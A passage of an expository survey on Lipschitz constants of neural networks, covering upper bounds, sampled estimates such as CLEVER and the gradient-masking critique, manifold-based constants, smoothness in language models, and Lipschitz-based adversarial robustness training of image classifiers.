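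Bounding a complete transformer also requires a limit on how large the inputs to each layer can become. Attention outputs are weighted averages, so they can't be longer than the longest vector being averaged. Transformers then add the layer's input back to its output, which can double the length if the weights don't change vector lengths. Because the slope can grow with the square of the length, doubling the length can quadruple the next layer's bound. Most transformers limit this growth by rescaling each word's vector to a standard length. This rescaling is very steep for short vectors, because dividing a vector of length 0.01 by its length magnifies small sideways changes a hundredfold.

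Another approach is to change attention itself. In the example, suppose the weight of word $j$ is proportional to $e^{-(x_1-x_j)^2}$, so that it depends on how close two words are and not on their product. The slope at the same input becomes

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1+4s^2e^{-s^2}}{1+2e^{-s^2}},$$

which stays below 1.65 for every $s$. Distant words now receive almost no weight, so they can no longer pull the average strongly in either direction. This is a different function from standard attention, however, so a bound for the modified network is not a bound for an existing model that uses dot products.

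## How is it estimated on real data, and which estimate can be trusted?

For big networks, upper bounds computed from the weights are usually too large to be useful. Researchers therefore also estimate the Lipschitz constant by running data through the network and measuring how steep it is at those inputs. The network may be steeper elsewhere, so the result is a lower bound, which can show that a network is sensitive but can't prove that it is safe. Where the true constant is known, though, the better sampled estimates are much closer to it than the product bound is.

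### Three estimates from samples

The simplest estimate comes straight from the definition. Take a sample $S$ of inputs, compute the ratio of output distance to input distance for every pair, and keep the largest. Another estimate computes the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each input and keeps the largest, and a third averages those norms:

$$\hat L_{\text{pairs}} = \max_{x \neq y \in S} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}, \qquad \hat L_{\max} = \max_{x \in S}\|J_f(x)\|_2, \qquad \hat L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\|J_f(x)\|_2.$$

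On a convex region, neither $\hat L_{\text{pairs}}$ nor $\hat L_{\max}$ can exceed the region's Lipschitz constant, so the larger of the two is the better estimate. Khromov and Singh compared them on a small fully connected network. At the start of training, the largest Jacobian norm was 0.369 and the largest ratio over pairs was 0.165. After 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the norm was 19.4 and the ratio was 8.8.

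Pairs give lower values than the Jacobian norm because a pair's ratio reflects the average steepness along the line between two inputs, in that one direction. The first section described a function that is flat except for a steep ramp of height 1. Two points 1 apart, on either side of the ramp, give a ratio of 1. The Jacobian norm at a point on the ramp is 1,000, and when the function has many input variables, the norm also covers every direction.

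Estimates from pairs of points are better than estimates from Jacobians when the data region has gaps. In the first section's example, every Jacobian was zero, but a pair of points at the edges of the gap gives the correct constant of 100. It therefore makes sense to compute both estimates when the classes may lie on separate surfaces.

The average Jacobian norm estimates the typical steepness at a data point rather than the Lipschitz constant. If one image in 10,000 has a Jacobian norm of 1,000 and all the others have a norm of 1, the average is about 1.1. Khromov and Singh point out that the average can be far below the maximum, so on its own it can't support claims about the Lipschitz constant. However, the average stabilises as the sample grows, while a sampled maximum tends to keep rising, which complicates comparisons between groups of unequal size, as a later section explains.

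### Why a sampled maximum cannot certify safety

If we underestimate the Lipschitz constant, we always overestimate how far an input can safely move. Suppose a classifier scores the correct class 1 higher than any other class, and this lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance the input moves. Then no change to the input shorter than $1/L$ can alter the prediction. If the true constant is 10, the safe distance is 0.1. If we instead use the steepest slope in our sample, and that slope is 5, we get a safe distance of 0.2, twice what the true constant guarantees.

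More samples help only if the steep region is large enough to hit. If it takes up one millionth of the volume, 100,000 random points will all miss it about 90% of the time. An attacker can follow the gradient towards such a region instead of searching at random.

### CLEVER

One way to improve on a sampled maximum is to extrapolate from it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this with a score called CLEVER, which estimates how far an input must move before the prediction changes. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class. If $g$ has local Lipschitz constant $L$ in a ball of radius $R$ around the input $x_0$, then for any change $\delta$ within the ball

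$$g(x_0+\delta) \;\ge\; g(x_0) - L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The rival can't overtake the predicted class as long as the right-hand side is positive, so every change shorter than $g(x_0)/L$ is safe. This part is a theorem. The difficulty is finding $L$, which CLEVER estimates as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball and compute the length of the gradient of $g$ at each.
2. Keep only the largest of these lengths.
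3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, and the fitted value is the estimate $\hat L$.
5. Return $g(x_0)/\hat L$ or $R$, whichever is smaller.

For a score that covers all rivals, the procedure runs once for each rival class and returns the smallest result.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a non-trivial distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit.

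For example, if the gradient lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the largest of 1,024 draws averages about 9.99, and the 500 maxima cluster just below 10. The fit uses the distribution of these maxima to place the limit at 10, although no draw reached it. But if one point in a billion has a gradient of length 1,000, the 512,000 draws have only a 0.05% chance of including such a point. If they miss it, the fit still gives 10.

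The theory also fits ReLU networks poorly. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden ReLU layer, the gradient length can take only finitely many values. With large enough batches, every batch maximum would equal the highest of these values, so there would be no reverse Weibull distribution to fit. They therefore rely on a statistical test, which found no significant mismatch between the fitted curve and the maxima for at least 93% of images in every setting. This supports the fit to the sampled maxima, but the test can't detect a steep region that no sample reached.

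Sampling uniformly from a ball also becomes a problem in high dimensions, because nearly all the points land close to the surface. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 collection has 3,072 numbers, and in a ball of that dimension about 95% of the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. Weng and colleagues used a ball of radius 5, so nearly all their points were between 4.995 and 5 away from the image. Attacks on their convolutional CIFAR network succeeded at an average distance of 0.195. The estimate therefore comes almost entirely from slopes far from where the prediction first changes.

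Weng and colleagues tested the scores with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the shortest change that makes the model choose a given wrong class. If the attack succeeds at a distance below the score, the score is not a valid lower bound. This happened for at most 4% of images with the image classifiers MobileNet and ResNet50, and for 15% to 25% with Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They note that these scores were only slightly too high.

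A larger failure appears in the averages for a small fully connected CIFAR network. With the second most likely class as the target, CLEVER's average score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of only 0.262. CLEVER still did much better than an older method by Wood and Zhang (1996), which fits an extreme-value distribution to slopes between pairs of points. On a convolutional network for MNIST digits with random target classes, the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.0, while CLEVER's average score was 1.2 and the older method's was 9.6.

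CLEVER is practical for large networks, though slow. On one graphics card, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3. At that speed, running 500 batches on Inception-v3 for one image and one target class takes about 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER fails at its main purpose, because an estimate of a bound is not a bound. The counterexample is a network $g$ that is very sensitive to its input. Put a staircase function in front of it that rounds each input number up to one of a fixed set of levels:

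$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

With $c = 255$ the rounding barely alters an image, and the network works almost as before. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a random sample is almost always zero. CLEVER then estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives the network the highest possible score, although the network is as easy to fool as before. Making gradients useless to an attacker without removing the network's weakness is called gradient masking.

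Goodfellow replaces each jump with a narrow ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. This answers the possible objection that CLEVER was never meant for functions with jumps, which have no finite constant. Narrowing the ramps increases the constant but makes a random input less likely to land on one. If the ramps take up a billionth of the range of a single input number, their slope is a billion and a random value has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing on one.

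The same problem can arise by accident, because computers round numbers and a very small slope can become exactly zero. For example, a sigmoid unit that computes $1/(1+e^{-kx})$ with $k = 10^6$ has a slope of 250,000 at $x=0$, but in single-precision arithmetic the usual formula returns a slope of exactly zero for every $x$ above about 0.00002. A user who knows about the masking may be able to correct for it, for example by removing the staircase. Goodfellow's main worry is that CLEVER gives no warning when a high score comes from lost gradients.

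In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe CLEVER in *On Extensions of CLEVER* as a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input. A designer can therefore keep the staircase when running the network forwards and treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. The procedure draws a point $x$ from the ball, rounds it to $h(x)$, and uses the gradient of $g$ at $h(x)$. This works because $h(x)$ is close to $x$.

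They tested the correction on 100 ImageNet photographs with DenseNet, a 121-layer network. One version of the network first cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and another first applied JPEG compression. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG. Neither form of masking raised the score when the correction was used.

The reply deals with masking that the tester knows about, which Goodfellow had already said might be correctable. It is less convincing on silent failures. Weng and colleagues point out that they use the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and compute gradients by automatic differentiation rather than from small differences in output. Neither step helps when a sigmoid inside the network saturates, as in the example above. The reply also does not answer the basic objection,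 and the Inception-v3 results show that the score can be too high without any deliberate masking.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* also proposes a second-order score, which uses the exact slope $b$ at the input and an estimate $a$ of the largest curvature in the ball. The lead of the predicted class then stays positive as long as

$$g(x_0) - b\,\|\delta\| - \tfrac12 a\,\|\delta\|^2 > 0.$$

On a seven-layer CIFAR network with smooth activations, the two scores were similar on average, at 0.049 and 0.036 for random targets, while the attack needed a perturbation of 0.264. The second-order score can't certify safety either, because it depends on a sampled maximum of curvature.

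### How far apart the estimates are

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) compares upper and lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant for AlexNet, up to its last convolutional layer. Multiplying the constants of the five layers gave an upper bound of about 2,510. The lower estimate was the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs. It was 0.0073, so the upper bound is about 340,000 times larger. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the upper and lower estimates were $9.67 \times 10^{12}$ and 0.048.

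(The AlexNet bound isn't comparable with the $3.62 \times 10^7$ in the previous section. It leaves out AlexNet's final layers and measures pixel values from 0 to 255.)

Part of the gap arises because the estimate from a million pairs is too low. Zou and colleagues also computed the largest singular value of AlexNet's Jacobian at each of 500 photographs, and the highest was 1.44. The true constant is therefore at least 1.44, about 200 times the estimate from pairs.

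The paper explains the difference by how the network varies around each photograph. The steepest direction changes from one photograph to the next, and the line to another photograph rarely points that way. The steepness also lasts only a short distance. When a photograph was moved along its steepest direction, the ratio of output change to input change was close to the Jacobian norm only for very small steps, much smaller than the distance between two different photographs.

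The estimate also depended on the choice of inputs. AlexNet's Jacobian norms were much smaller on average, and varied less, for images of random noise than for photographs of a tench (a kind of fish). An estimate from random noise would therefore have made the network look smoother than it is on real data.

The gap is much larger for deeper networks. For ResNet50 on 200,000 ImageNet images, Khromov and Singh found the product bound to be about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest Jacobian norm. The bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. A range that wide barely constrains the true constant, so we need to know whether the constant lies near the bottom of it.

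### Reasons to trust the lower estimate

Khromov and Singh argue that the largest Jacobian norm at the training points is close to the true Lipschitz constant, at least for the effective constant, which covers the data and their neighbourhood. Their clearest evidence is a toy problem with two inputs, where they could search almost everywhere. They trained a classifier on three overlapping classes in a square with sides of length 10. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, within 6% of the 144.2 found at a million points spread over the whole square. The product bound was 389.1.

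They suggest this is because a classifier changes fastest near the boundary between two classes, and some training points lie close to it. They think the same holds for real images, because adversarial examples show that these images usually lie close to a boundary.

They also looked for inputs where larger networks are steeper. For ResNet18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and made a million weighted blends of them. The blends had higher norms than ordinary images, but less than twice as high. Adding adversarial examples for CIFAR-10, or unusual inputs for a small synthetic dataset called MNIST1D, raised the estimate only slightly.

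All these checks also rely on sampling, so they can't rule out a steeper place that every search missed. A million points cover a square densely but almost none of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Small networks with a tight upper bound provide stronger evidence. For the MNIST networks of Pauli and colleagues and of Latorre and colleagues, described in the previous section, the steepest sampled slope was within about 5% of the proven bound, and so of the true constant.

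We can therefore reasonably treat the largest Jacobian norm as the best available estimate for a large network, and the product bound as nearly irrelevant to how the network behaves on data. Khromov and Singh use the Jacobian norm to study how the Lipschitz constant relates to generalisation, which a later section covers. But nobody has a tight upper bound for a network the size of ResNet50, so we can only extrapolate the estimate's accuracy at that scale from smaller networks.

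The choice of estimate can affect conclusions about how a Lipschitz constant changes, as well as how large it is. When Khromov and Singh trained a network with 256 hidden units, the lower estimate of its Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold, so either would have led to a similar conclusion. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower estimate grew 40-fold and the upper bound only 10-fold. Someone who tracked only the upper bound would have concluded that training increased the wider network's constant much less than the lower estimate suggests.

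The lower estimate also takes a lot of computation. For ResNet50, each Jacobian contains about 150 million numbers. Covering all of ImageNet requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, while training the network for 90 epochs requires about 106,000 gradient computations, each on a batch of 1,024 images. Khromov and Singh estimate that measuring one saved version of the model on the full dataset takes almost as much computation as training it. They therefore used subsets of the data, and report that the estimate varied little between them.

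The values reported for the vision transformer (an image classifier built on self-attention) are all sampled, because standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The sample was 50,000 ImageNet images.

### Distance along the data

A Jacobian at a data point covers every direction in the input space, including directions in which real data never vary. Take the function

$$f(x, y) = (x,\; 100y)$$

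and suppose that all the data lie on the line $y=0$. The Jacobian stretches the $y$ direction by 100 at every point, so its spectral norm is 100. But any two data points differ only in $x$, and $f$ preserves the distance between them. The constant is 100 in the surrounding space (the ambient space) and 1 along the data.

Restricting the samples to real data does not remove this difference, because $\hat L_{\max}$ is still 100 at every data point, while the estimate from pairs is 1. To get 1 from the Jacobian, we have to multiply it by a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors along the data surface, and then take the spectral norm. Here the only such direction is $(1,0)$, which the Jacobian leaves at length 1. The difference may partly explain why pairs of photographs gave such a low figure for AlexNet, though Zou and colleagues didn't test this.

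Which of the two constants to use depends on the purpose. For adversarial robustness, 100 is the right number, because an attacker can move an input off the line, and a step of 0.01 in the $y$ direction changes the output by 1. For how smoothly the output varies across the inputs the model will normally receive, 1 is the better number.

On a curved surface, the length of the path also matters. *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* defines the manifold Lipschitz constant of a function with a single output as the smallest $L$ for which

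$$|f(x_1)-f(x_2)| \le L\, d_{\mathcal M}(x_1,x_2),$$

where $d_{\mathcal M}$ is the length of the shortest path between the points along the data surface $\mathcal M$. Imagine data along a horseshoe whose ends are 0.1 apart in a straight line and 10 apart along the curve. If the output is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, the straight-line ratio is 10 and the ratio along the curve is 0.1. A function can therefore change slowly along the data and still look steep in ordinary distance.

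The paper's method trains a model to have the smallest possible manifold constant while keeping its average error below a chosen level. The surface is unknown, so the method estimates slopes from differences between neighbouring data points, giving closer neighbours more weight. Training then alternates between adjusting the model and increasing the penalty at the points where the slope is largest. An older method, manifold regularisation, penalises only the average slope along the surface, so a few very steep places can remain.

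In one example, two classes formed interlocking half-moons, each with one labelled point and 200 unlabelled ones. When the moons were close together, penalising the average slope failed to separate them, but limiting the largest slope along the data still worked. Limiting the slope measured in straight-line distance amounts to assuming that the data are spread evenly over the plane.

*Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* also reports two experiments with physical machines. One model predicted how far a ground robot's motion would differ from a standard physical model's prediction as the robot turned on grass or pavement. The other predicted the next state of a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) flying in circles. The table gives the prediction errors (lower is better).

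| Training method | Robot, grass | Robot, pavement | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothness term | 0.42 | 0.0120 | 0.00666 |
| Smoothness in ordinary distance | 0.31 | 0.0065 | 0.00734 |
| Average slope along the data | 0.38 | 0.0045 | 0.00625 |
| Largest slope along the data | 0.25 | 0.0032 | 0.00237 |

Limiting the largest slope along the data gave the lowest error each time. For the quadrotor, a smoothness term based on ordinary distance did slightly worse than no smoothness term. These tests were small, though. The quadrotor data came from two 12-second flights along similar paths, so the test flight closely resembled the training flight. The experiments also limit the constant during training and don't measure it on a finished network. Measuring it on a large image or language model would require a good estimate of the data surface, and ordinary distance reliably approximates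 distance along that surface only between close neighbours.

### Smoothness across the layers of a language model

For language models, Jukić measures smoothness one layer at a time. Text consists of separate words, and we can't change a word by a tiny amount, so the derivatives are with respect to the vectors that represent the words. Computing a full Jacobian for every layer and every input would be too expensive. The thesis therefore uses Hutchinson's estimator, which works without constructing the matrix:

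1. Draw a vector $v$ of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one for each output of the layer.
2. Multiply each output by its random number and add up the results.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the layer's input. The gradient equals $v^\top J$.
4. Square the length of the gradient, average over several random vectors, and take the square root.

The result estimates the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. The previous section's example matrix, which multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, has a spectral norm of 3. For this matrix, step 4 averages $9v_1^2 + v_2^2$, which has a mean of 10, so the estimate converges to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

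The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, but it can be much larger. If a layer of BERT passed on a 768-dimensional vector unchanged, its Jacobian would have a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 27.7. The Frobenius norm measures the total stretching in all directions, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on the worst direction. The Frobenius norm at one input is an upper bound on the slope there, but the slope may be steeper at other inputs, so the norm can be above or below the layer's Lipschitz constant.

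Jukić uses these norms in a training penalty called JACHESS, which discourages large first and second derivatives in the layers of a language model. The penalty worked best when each layer's share was proportional to how smooth that layer was before fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the penalty made models more robust to noise in the word vectors and to masked words. It also improved their accuracy on new data and made their stated confidence more reliable.

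The thesis also uses the Besov smoothness index, written $\alpha$, which depends on how quickly a function's changes shrink over smaller and smaller distances. If a function jumps from 0 to 1 at one point, its Lipschitz constant is infinite. But shifting the function sideways by a small distance $t$ changes its value only on a stretch of length $t$, so the total change is $t$. If we measure change by this total, the index is 1. The index can therefore indicate some smoothness despite a sharp change in a small region, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest slope.

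To estimate the index for a layer, Jukić follows a method by Elisha and Dekel. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the labels from the layer's vectors. It then breaks the forest's prediction into many small corrections, called wavelets, and rebuilds it from only the $m$ most important ones. The error $\sigma_m$ of the rebuilt prediction falls roughly as

$$\log \sigma_m \approx \log c - \alpha \log m,$$

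where $c$ is a constant for the layer. If using four times as many wavelets halves the error, $\alpha$ is 1/2. A higher $\alpha$ means that a few simple corrections capture most of the relation between the vectors and the labels.

Unlike Jacobian norms, this index is unaffected by the rescaling that makes encoders' Lipschitz constants hard to compare. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, so multiplying all the vectors by 10 moves the thresholds but leaves the same points on each side. But the index measures how smoothly the labels vary across the representation, not how smoothly the encoder maps inputs into it. An encoder could separate the classes neatly and score well on the index while greatly stretching small changes in the input.

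Jukić applies the index to active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects examples for people to label next. The BEAST method uses the index to determine when to stop training, so no labelled examples have to be set aside for this. Combining BEAST with longer training made active learning more effective on tasks such as classifying questions and news topics.

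## What did the early work on convolutional networks show about robustness?

Researchers have linked large Lipschitz constants to fragile networks since the first studies of adversarial examples in deep image classifiers. By 2018, several groups had trained convolutional networks to have smaller constants, and many of these networks withstood attacks better than ordinary ones. But the training usually changed other things too. There is also much less evidence that the constant predicts how robust an ordinary network is.

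### Adversarial examples and the bounds for AlexNet

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong label $l$. The altered image also had to be a valid one, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest change exactly is too hard, so they minimised

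$$c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\, l),$$

where the loss is small when the network confidently predicts $l$. The number $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They used a standard gradient-based optimiser and searched for a value of $c$ at which the label changed but the image barely did.

This worked for every image they tried, in every network. For AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The network classified photographs altered in this way as ostriches. For a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to reduce accuracy to zero, although random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors. (Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that Biggio and colleagues independently showed that small changes can fool support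 vector machines and neural networks. Biggio is also an author of *Lipschitz Thinking*.)

To explain this fragility, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each AlexNet layer. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency of an image separately, so they could take the largest spectral norm among a set of small matrices, one for each frequency. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Although no single bound exceeds 11, the product of all eight is about 793,000.

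They warned that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples". As the previous section showed, the product of the layer bounds can be thousands of times larger than any slope found on real images. They added that a small bound does guarantee that no adversarial examples exist. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training but didn't test this.

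The bound has to be small compared with the margin, however, because rescaling the final scores changes the constant but not the predictions.

### From a margin to a safe distance

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the guarantee in the form that later work uses. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant $L$, and let $t$ be the correct class. The margin is

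$$m = F_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} F_i(x).$$

Suppose the input changes by $\delta$, and let $a_i$ be the resulting change in the score of class $i$. The lead of the correct class over any rival $j$ is then

$$F_t(x+\delta) - F_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m - |a_t - a_j|.$$

We can bound the last term in three steps:

$$|a_t - a_j| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\sqrt{a_t^2 + a_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

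The leftmost inequality holds because $2(a_t^2+a_j^2) - (a_t-a_j)^2 = (a_t+a_j)^2$, which can't be negative. The middle one holds because two entries of a vector can't be longer than the whole vector, and the rightmost one is the definition of $L$. The correct class therefore stays ahead of every rival as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius. Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse, and its Lipschitz constant is 10. The margin is 2, so the certified radius is $2/(10\sqrt2)$, or about 0.141. Doubling all the scores doubles both the margin and the constant, so the radius stays the same, which solves the scaling problem.

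The factor $\sqrt2$ covers the case in which the correct score falls as much as another score rises. If each moves by 1, the output vector moves by only $\sqrt2$, but the margin shrinks by 2. The function $F(x) = (x, -x)$ shows that the factor is necessary. It has constant $\sqrt2$ and its margin at $x=1$ is 2, so the formula gives a radius of 1, which is exactly the distance to the point where the two scores are equal. Brau and colleagues give a general formula for other norms, in which the factor becomes 2 if we use the $\infty$-norm for both inputs and outputs.

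The layer bounds for AlexNet give a nearly useless guarantee. Even with a margin of 10, the guaranteed radius is only about 0.000009. Changing one pixel by a single brightness level moves the input by 0.004, over 400 times as far.

The formula also implies that if a network has a finite Lipschitz constant, any correctly classified image with a positive margin has a ball around it that contains no adversarial examples, though the ball may be tiny. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but dense, like the rational numbers, so that some lie arbitrarily close to almost any image. This can't be literally true for such correctly classified images.

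Tsuzuku and colleagues also prove a sharper version for networks that end in a linear layer. If $L_{\text{sub}}$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, and $w_i$ is the row of weights that produces the score of class $i$, then the lead of class $t$ over class $j$ shrinks by at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_t - w_j\|$ per unit of distance the input moves. Similar classes, such as two breeds of cat, may have similar rows of weights, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. This version accounts for that because $\|w_t - w_j\|$ is small when the rows are similar.

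### Keeping every layer's constant near 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to train image classifiers with this property. A matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1 has spectral norm 1. After each ordinary training step, they moved every weight matrix $W$ a little towards this form:

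$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W.$$

This update replaces each singular value $s$ with $s + \beta s(1-s^2)$. Values below 1 rise and, for small $\beta$, values somewhat above 1 fall. With $\beta = 1/2$, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But Cisse and colleagues set $\beta$ much lower, at 0.0003 for CIFAR images, and applied the update only once after each training step. The singular values ended up close to 1 but not exactly 1, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, the method gives no strict bound. Small excesses can compound across layers, because the product of 28 layer constants of 1.1 is about 14.

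Residual layers need a further change, because the sum $x + h(x)$ can have a constant of 2 even if $h$ has a constant of 1. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to 1, which keeps the constant at 1 or below.

Cisse and colleagues tested the method mainly on wide residual networks, which had 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes). They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent on unaltered images and on images changed by about 1% and 2.2% of their length as vectors. The last row is for adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data.

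| Network | CIFAR-10, unaltered | 1% | 2.2% | CIFAR-100, unaltered | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Near-orthogonal weights only | 95.82 | 78.79 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| Full Parseval network | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |

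The full Parseval network was more accurate than the ordinary one in every column, and by more than ten percentage points on CIFAR-100 at the 1% level. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, a 16-layer version gained less than one point at that level and lost a quarter of a point on unaltered images. The near-orthogonal weights can't account for the whole improvement, because a network with only this change was less accurate than the ordinary one at the 2.2% level. Adversarial training helped more than the Parseval method in every column for attacked images.

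It isn't clear that a smaller Lipschitz constant caused the gains. Cisse and colleagues report the singular values of individual layers but no constant for a whole network. Their method also replaced sums with averages, sped up training and spread the representations over many more dimensions. In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with their method, capturing 99% of the variation in the third layer's activations took 82% of the available dimensions, compared with 0.5% under ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights.

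Tsuzuku and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the constraints left out the networks' batch normalisation layers and therefore couldn't control the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its typical spread across training examples. If the penalty makes a layer's weights ten times smaller, the spread also becomes ten times smaller, and dividing by it restores the output's original size.

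### Including the margin in training

Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-margin training, which builds the certified radius into the loss. The user chooses a target radius $c$. During training, the method estimates an upper bound $L$ on the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, including batch normalisation, and adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss.

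The earlier photograph scored 5 for cat and 3 for dog. If $L=10$ and the target radius is 0.1, the method adds 1.41 to dog's score, making it 4.41, so cat still wins. With a target of 0.2, it adds 2.83 and dog's score becomes 5.83, which beats cat's, so the photograph counts as a mistake in training. The network can correct this by widening the margin or lowering $L$. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't help, because the amount added also becomes ten times larger.

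The bound needs little extra computation, about as much as adding one example to each training batch. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the method with three others on SVHN, using a wide residual network with 16 layers. One of the others was spectral norm regularisation, which penalises large spectral norms and was originally meant to reduce test error. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 100 steps. The columns after the first give accuracy in per cent at increasing Euclidean distances from the original image.

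| Training | Unaltered | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

Against this stronger attack, Parseval training did slightly worse than plain weight decay. The test may be a little unfair to Parseval training, since Tsuzuku and colleagues describe adding its penalty on the weights but don't mention its weighted averages. Spectral norm regularisation was slightly better than weight decay at a distance of 0.2 and slightly worse at 0.5 and 1.0. Lipschitz-margin training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about two points, but at a distance of 0.5 the network was more than twice as accurate as any of the others. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to the wider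 margins and the treatment of batch normalisation, but didn't test the two separately.

The MNIST experiments used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The median certified radius was 0.012 with ordinary training and 1.02 with Lipschitz-margin training. Changing a single pixel can move an image by at most 1, so after Lipschitz-margin training no single-pixel change can alter the prediction for more than half of the test images.

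Most of this 85-fold increase came from a tighter bound. DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest decision boundary, fooled the ordinary network at a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times the certified radius. After Lipschitz-margin training, the attack distance was typically only 1.72 times the certified radius, implying a distance of about 1.75. The distance needed to fool the network had therefore nearly doubled, while the ratio of that distance to the certified radius had fallen almost 50-fold. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the steepest slope that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find for the ordinary network, and 1.4 times after Lipschitz-margin training.

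Stronger guarantees reduce accuracy. A second SVHN network, with modified layers and a target radius of 0.1, had a median certified radius of more than 0.08, compared with 0.029 for the one in the table, but its accuracy fell to 86%. If the target radius is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which nobody can fool because it ignores the image. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a similar trade-off in linear MNIST classifiers. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1 more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the classifier, but the test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

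### Separating the penalty from other changes

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, penalised slopes measured on data instead of norms computed from weights. For each batch of training images, their method computes the slope of the loss with respect to the input at each image and adds a penalty proportional to the largest slope. Because the loss is a single number, this takes much less computation than a full Jacobian, but it penalises only one direction in the space of class scores.

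Their best-known comparison is for ResNeXt-34, a 34-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. The estimated Lipschitz constant was 13.70 for the undefended network and 1.32 for the regularised one. These figures are the largest Jacobian norms on test images, with the $\infty$-norm for outputs, so they are lower estimates of the true constants. The product bounds for the networks in the study ranged from $10^{12}$ to $10^{23}$, and none of the results certifies robustness.

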